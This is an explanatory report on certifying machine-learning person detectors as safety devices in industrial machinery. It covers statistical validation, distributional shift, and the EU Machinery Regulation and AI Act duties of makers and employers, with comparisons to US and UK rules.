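Engineers in other industries are more willing to accept statistical evidence. ISO 8800 has covered the safety of AI in road vehicles since late 2024. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a post on the trade blog Embedded Computing Design, describes the standard as a move from deterministic proof toward empirical validation. Developers have to define the conditions of safe operation, show that the vehicle enforces them while driving, and provide evidence of safe behaviour across a representative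 range of real situations.

According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), experts from China and the United States are jointly leading work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles that combines quantitative limits with monitoring in operation. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives one incident per 10,000 operating hours as the limit for automated driving, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. That is 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 33 times the upper limit for PL c, although an "incident" may not be the same as a dangerous failure.

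The same reasoning can apply to a workplace. No protective device works in every situation, and IFA itself reports that people are injured on saws because the conventional guard is badly adjusted. If regulators accept a guard with that weakness, it seems inconsistent to require a camera to be perfect. A maker with many identical devices can also collect evidence quickly. A thousand cameras running around the clock accumulate a million hours in six weeks, which would support PL c with 95% confidence if there were no dangerous failures.

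For the saw, even a modest number of tests might go a long way. Altendorf refers to thousands of tests of all kinds. If 5,000 of them had been independent hand tests without a miss, the miss probability would probably be below 0.06%. If a hand slipped toward the blade once every 1,000 hours, this would mean fewer than 6 × 10⁻⁷ missed hands per hour, well within the limit for PL c. If it happened every hour, the bound would be 200 times the limit. (A designer would have to be careful here, because the choice of the required grade already takes into account how often people are exposed to the hazard.)

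All of these figures depend on future hands resembling those in the test. Pooling data from many sites is of limited help, because an average can hide a failure at one site. If a new kind of glove at one site in 1,000 makes misses there 100 times as frequent, the average over all sites rises by only about 10%. The maker could easily overlook that rise, even though the saw had become much more dangerous for the operators at that site.

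Monitoring is supposed to catch the exceptional site, so the statistical case depends on how well the monitor works. The case is fairly good where a designer can control the inputs. For example, a camera that checks under its own lamp whether a steel part sits correctly in a fixture gets few unexpected inputs. Current monitors do not justify removing the conventional device when the detector has to recognize people, who may wear anything and adopt any posture. IFA's demand for proof covering every situation is stricter than necessary, but on current evidence a reasonable statistical standard would probably have led to the same decision about the saw.

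The decision also has few drawbacks there, because the blade guard has to stay anyway to protect against chips and dust. It has more drawbacks in a robot cell, where a light barrier stops the arm for every passing vehicle, and outdoors, where Beckers sees AI as a way to avoid needless stops in difficult conditions.

### Products certified since 2022

A formal route to approval exists. In *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, the Danish Technological Institute offers to examine learned safety functions, such as a camera that detects people around robots. The examinations cover models that finish learning before they go into use. The institute describes itself as one of the few European bodies approved for this work, but it names no product that has passed.

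Most person detectors on sale only give warnings, so the question of approving them as protective devices does not arise. ifm (2026) launched a camera for construction and agricultural machines that uses a built-in neural network to recognise people up to 30 metres away. The company sells it as "an additional layer of protection" that alerts the operator. Larger suppliers of safety equipment are still at the research stage. B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety* reports that the sensor maker Sick and the chip maker Nvidia are evaluating how AI and simulation could make machine safety more flexible, but announces no certified product.

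A new ultrasonic sensor that detects people has obtained a full certificate. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* describes a three-dimensional sensor rated PL d, with fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Because it locates people and obstacles by sound, it probably depends much less on what people look like than a camera-based detector does. The article does not mention machine learning, so the certificate is no precedent for a learned detector.

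Sonair also says that no combination of camera and AI currently offers certified perception. Sonair has an interest in that claim, which conflicts with Invanta's announcement of a certified camera sensor in 2025. Whether Invanta's sensor is the first learned protective device depends on what its certificate covers. A certificate for only the processor and the stop output would not cover the model's missed detections, and the saw's PL c rating probably doesn't either. A buyer should ask which people, clothes, postures and lighting the tests included, what miss rate the test body accepted, and whether the machine still needs another protective device.

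## What does the law require?

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require companies that sell in the European Union to get an outside body's approval for certain protective devices that use machine learning. It replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation applies to the maker of a machine. If the workplace changes later, much of the responsibility lies with the employer under other laws.

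### Which learned systems need an outside assessment

For most machines, the maker checks conformity itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machinery with a built-in system of this kind that has not been sold separately, and it applies only to that system.

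For everything in Part A, the maker must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The maker can choose between three procedures:

- In a type examination, the body examines the design and issues a certificate, and the maker ensures that every later unit matches it.
- Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the maker's quality system.
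- In a unit verification, the body examines one individual machine, which suits a robot cell that exists only once.

A certified component needs no second certificate when another company builds it into a machine. That company must judge, without the notified body, whether the component suits the machine and its surroundings.

Part B includes table saws and "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Makers of these products need a notified body unless they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a review of about 670 standards was nearly complete in April, and the Commission will restrict the use of those that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A company that sells a person detector that uses machine learning will therefore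 probably need a notified body for now, whichever part of the list applies.

Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but the Commission expects products with such certificates to meet the new AI requirements too, with a supplementary certificate if necessary.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Whether Part A applies to a frozen model, such as the one in the table-saw cameras, is disputed.

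The narrow reading is based on the law's wording. A model that cannot change does not evolve, and "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to the entry if every learned model qualified. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving". The safety requirements also mention a machine's "learning phase", which suggests that the legislators had learning during use in mind.

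The broad reading starts from the recitals, which justify outside assessment by characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". The first two apply to a frozen neural network as much as to one that keeps learning. The exemption also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but nobody programmed the rules by which a network recognises a person. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, concludes that the entries cover models that makers train and then freeze before use. Intertek would gain customers from that reading, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

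The broad reading better serves the regulation's purpose, although the wording favours the narrow one. Distributional shift, for example, is a risk that comes from dependence on data, and freezing the model does not remove it. An official guide to the regulation is in preparation, including work by a group on AI, but the Commission has confirmed that the guide will not be binding. Cautious makers can avoid the dispute by having a frozen model examined anyway, for example by the Danish Technological Institute, but that does not settle what the law requires.

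The dispute matters most when a company develops a detector for its own machines. If a robot maker builds a camera system with a frozen model into its robot cells and never sells the system separately, the Part B entry for person detectors probably does not apply, because the regulation defines a safety component as something a company places on the market independently. Industrial robots are not on the list either. Under the narrow reading, the maker could assess the system without a third party, although failing to detect a person would be just as dangerous as with a purchased detector.

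The question will also matter more for separately sold detectors once harmonised standards cover them. A maker that follows those standards could then do without a notified body under the narrow reading, but not under the broad one.

### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the original plan, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, changed this by moving machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly.

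The AI Act still determines which systems in machinery are high-risk. It also lets member states permit tests under real working conditions, provided they first set up a framework with safeguards.

The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation to replace the duties that no longer apply directly. It will do so by a delegated act, a law that the Commission makes and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on data, robustness, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties begin for high-risk AI in other products.

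Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a critical commentary, reports that the Commission has launched a proposal for the act. The July regulation sets the subjects the act must cover but leaves open the details, including how a maker should show that training data represent a workplace.

Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, makers can use those developed for the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets them counts as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This is of limited help for now, because most of those requirements will not exist until the delegated act applies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers without harmonised standards to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, to also consider the state of science and technology.

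The July regulation also clarified what the AI Act means by a "safety component". A component now fulfils a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance.

The German test bodies' category of "assistance system" does not match this definition. They do not count the table-saw cameras as a safety function, although the cameras are plainly meant to prevent injuries. Calling the cameras an assistance system would probably not bring them under the exclusion for user assistance, which seems to mean help with the work itself.

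The definition also still includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. A model that may cancel a laser scanner's command to stop automated guided vehicles should therefore count as a safety component, even if its maker says its purpose is to increase production.

A safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires a third-party assessment of the product. The dispute over frozen models therefore also affects whether the robot's built-in detector is high-risk. If the robot maker may assess the detector without a third party, the detector is probably not high-risk, and the new requirements on data and monitoring would not apply to it either. The answer is less clear for products in Part B, because they need a notified body only when the maker doesn't follow suitable standards.

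### Duties that concern distributional shift

Three articles of the AI Act deal most directly with distributional shift. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires the maker to actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.

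The table compares these duties, and those on records and incidents, with what the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027.

| Problem | AI Act duty that the delegated act must reflect | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The training data do not resemble the workplace | Representative data, suited to the intended setting | No rule on training data, but the machine must be safe in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable conditions |
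| Conditions change during use | Consistent accuracy and robustness | Control systems must withstand outside influences, and protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command |
| Accuracy falls after sale | Active monitoring by the maker | Sample tests and a register of complaints where appropriate, and correction of machines that the maker believes do not comply |
| Someone has to find out why a person was missed | Automatic logs and reports of serious incidents | For self-evolving systems, a record of safety-related decisions, which the maker must enable and which lasts one year |

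Taken literally, the regulation requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command, and a detector that silently misses a person in a fire suit does neither. However, where the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet an objective, a general principle in the regulation requires the maker to come as close to it as possible. A notified body therefore has to decide how many misses are acceptable, and the regulation gives no number.

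The Machinery Regulation already covers part of the problem of shift. The risk assessment has to consider changes the maker can foresee, such as a plant buying new overalls or low sun shining through a door, and how a self-evolving system's behaviour is meant to develop. But a general duty to foresee problems is weaker than a duty to check for them. If a maker never considered protective suits, Article 72 would still require it to collect data that might reveal the misses, while the Machinery Regulation mostly requires action once the maker has reason to believe something is wrong.

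Some workplace systems, such as a camera that checks whether workers wear helmets, are not machinery and have no dangerous moving parts to control. If an employer uses such a camera to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, it may be high-risk under a separate part of the AI Act that covers employment. The duties in that part apply directly from 2 December 2027.

### Double assessment or a gap in protection

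The case for removing machinery from the AI Act's direct rules is that makers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the change as a simplification that makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI with a safety function. According to the recitals to the July regulation, late standards and late preparations by national authorities had also made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under a single law, a maker can treat failure to detect a person as one risk in one assessment, whether the cause is a broken cable or a gap in the training data.

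But the AI Act already allowed makers to combine its risk and quality management with the procedures of other product laws. The same recitals state that the AI Act complements those laws "without duplicating them". Makers could therefore already avoid some of the double work. The better argument for the change may be that engineers who know machinery should decide how to apply the requirements.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes an earlier request for a delay from four European associations, whose members make construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and material-handling equipment. The associations wanted to postpone the third-party assessment of self-evolving systems until at least 24 months after the official guide had clarified the subject, because they argued that makers could not choose a software design while the meaning of the entries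 was uncertain. In an updated version in early 2026, they dropped the request on AI without giving a reason and kept only the one on cybersecurity. Their cost estimate of more than a million euros for each platform also concerned cybersecurity, so it is little help in estimating the cost of assessing a learned detector.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay, arguing in November 2025 that it would create more uncertainty and more non-compliant machines, and that machines with AI in a safety function are rightly considered high-risk. The July regulation left the Machinery Regulation's starting date unchanged, and in April the Commission foresaw no delay for the cybersecurity provisions either.

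An article in Social Europe argues that machinery will lack rules equivalent to the AI Act duties until the delegated act applies, and that voluntary standards cannot replace them. In its example, an AI braking system on a forklift fails to recognise a colleague, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure.

This is a fair description of the rules on training data, but the gap is narrower than it appears. The AI Act's duties for products had not begun when machinery left its direct scope. They were due to start in August 2027, and the July regulation postponed them to August 2028 for other products too. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will be protected a year later than originally planned, but no later than other products. If the Commission's act is late or weak, however, the AI Act's duties will no longer apply to machinery as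 a fallback.

The forklift example is also only partly out of date. From January 2027, makers of self-evolving systems must enable a record of safety-related decisions, but this record is only for showing conformity when a national authority asks. The driver or a safety representative would have no right to it under that rule. If frozen models don't count as self-evolving, the rule might not require a record for the forklift at all.

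A delay can have lasting effects, because machinery has to meet the requirements that apply when it goes on sale or into service. The deadline for the new AI requirements comes slightly more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Unless the delegated act provides otherwise, a robot cell sold in that period could run for many years without its maker having to show that the training data were representative.

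### Who must act when the site changes

The law gives duties to both the system's maker, who knows what the training data contain, and the employer, who knows when workers will get new overalls. Only a few provisions connect these duties.

The law requires the maker to tell users about the remaining risks. Where applicable, machines must also let users test their safety functions and come with any special equipment and instructions needed for the tests. An employer can therefore reasonably ask the supplier of a person detector for a test procedure that staff can repeat after each change at the site.

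| Change after installation | Maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| New overalls, lamps or walkway | Must have designed for changes that were reasonably foreseeable | Reassesses the risk and adds protection if necessary |
| Software update that the maker planned | Must have included it in the risk assessment | Checks that the machine is still safe at the site |
| The plant retrains the model itself | Must have prevented changes to settings that could create danger | May take on the maker's legal duties |
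| The maker learns that the detector misses people in a certain suit | Must correct, withdraw or recall a detector that does not comply, and inform the authorities if it presents a risk | Provides other protection wherever people wear the suit |

The third row depends on whether retraining is a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes further protection necessary, such as an additional protective device that requires changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must have the affected machine's conformity reassessed.

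A plant that retrains its detector on recent images probably becomes the manufacturer if the detector then misses so many crouching workers that the cell needs a light barrier connected to the safety controls. A smaller increase in misses might not have that effect, but the plant can't know which case applies unless it measures the miss rate before and after retraining. If new overalls cause the same increase, nobody has modified the machine, so the employer's duties come only from workplace law.

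The Machinery Regulation leaves the protection of workers during use to the member states, within limits, and two older EU directives set the minimum. Directive 89/391 requires employers to assess risks and to adjust their protective measures when circumstances change. Directive 2009/104 requires work equipment to suit the conditions at the workplace. If safety depends on how the equipment is installed, a competent person must inspect it before first use and again after assembly at a new site. The duty to respond to changing circumstances fits changes such as a new uniform or night shift well, although neither directive mentions training data.

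The AI Act would have added more specific duties for employers that use high-risk systems, such as monitoring their operation and informing the supplier of risks. The delegated act does not have to reflect these duties. Rules on an employer's conduct would also fit poorly among the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements, which concern design and construction. After 2028, the maker may therefore have a specific duty to look for drift, while the employer, who sees the site every day, has only a general duty.

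### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no rule specifically for AI in safety programmes. Its rules bind employers, while manufacturers mainly face lawsuits if a defective product injures someone. OSHA's general rule on machine guarding requires employers to protect workers from moving parts and lists electronic safety devices as one way to do this. The rule does not forbid detectors that use machine learning or limit how often they may miss what they are meant to detect.

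Where no specific rule applies, employers still have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty is difficult to apply to unfamiliar inputs because the hazard must be recognised. Before the first incident, an employer might argue that nobody knew the detector would miss a new kind of suit. That argument is much weaker after a near miss or a warning from the manufacturer. The American approach can therefore address a known weakness, but it doesn't require anyone to look for one before the machine is sold.

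The United Kingdom has two sets of rules for makers. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) told the Northern Ireland Assembly in August that the Machinery Regulation is among the EU laws in the Windsor Framework, the agreement on trade rules for Northern Ireland. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) treats the July regulation as a replacement EU act, which suggests that its changes to the Machinery Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland too.

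Great Britain's Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 are based on the older EU directive, which has no entry for self-evolving systems, and an EU delegated act does not bind Great Britain. A company could therefore face different duties for the same robot cell in Belfast and in Birmingham. The difference is smaller for employers, because both British law and the EU directive on work equipment require them to choose equipment that suits the workplace and to inspect it at a new location if its safety depends on the installation.
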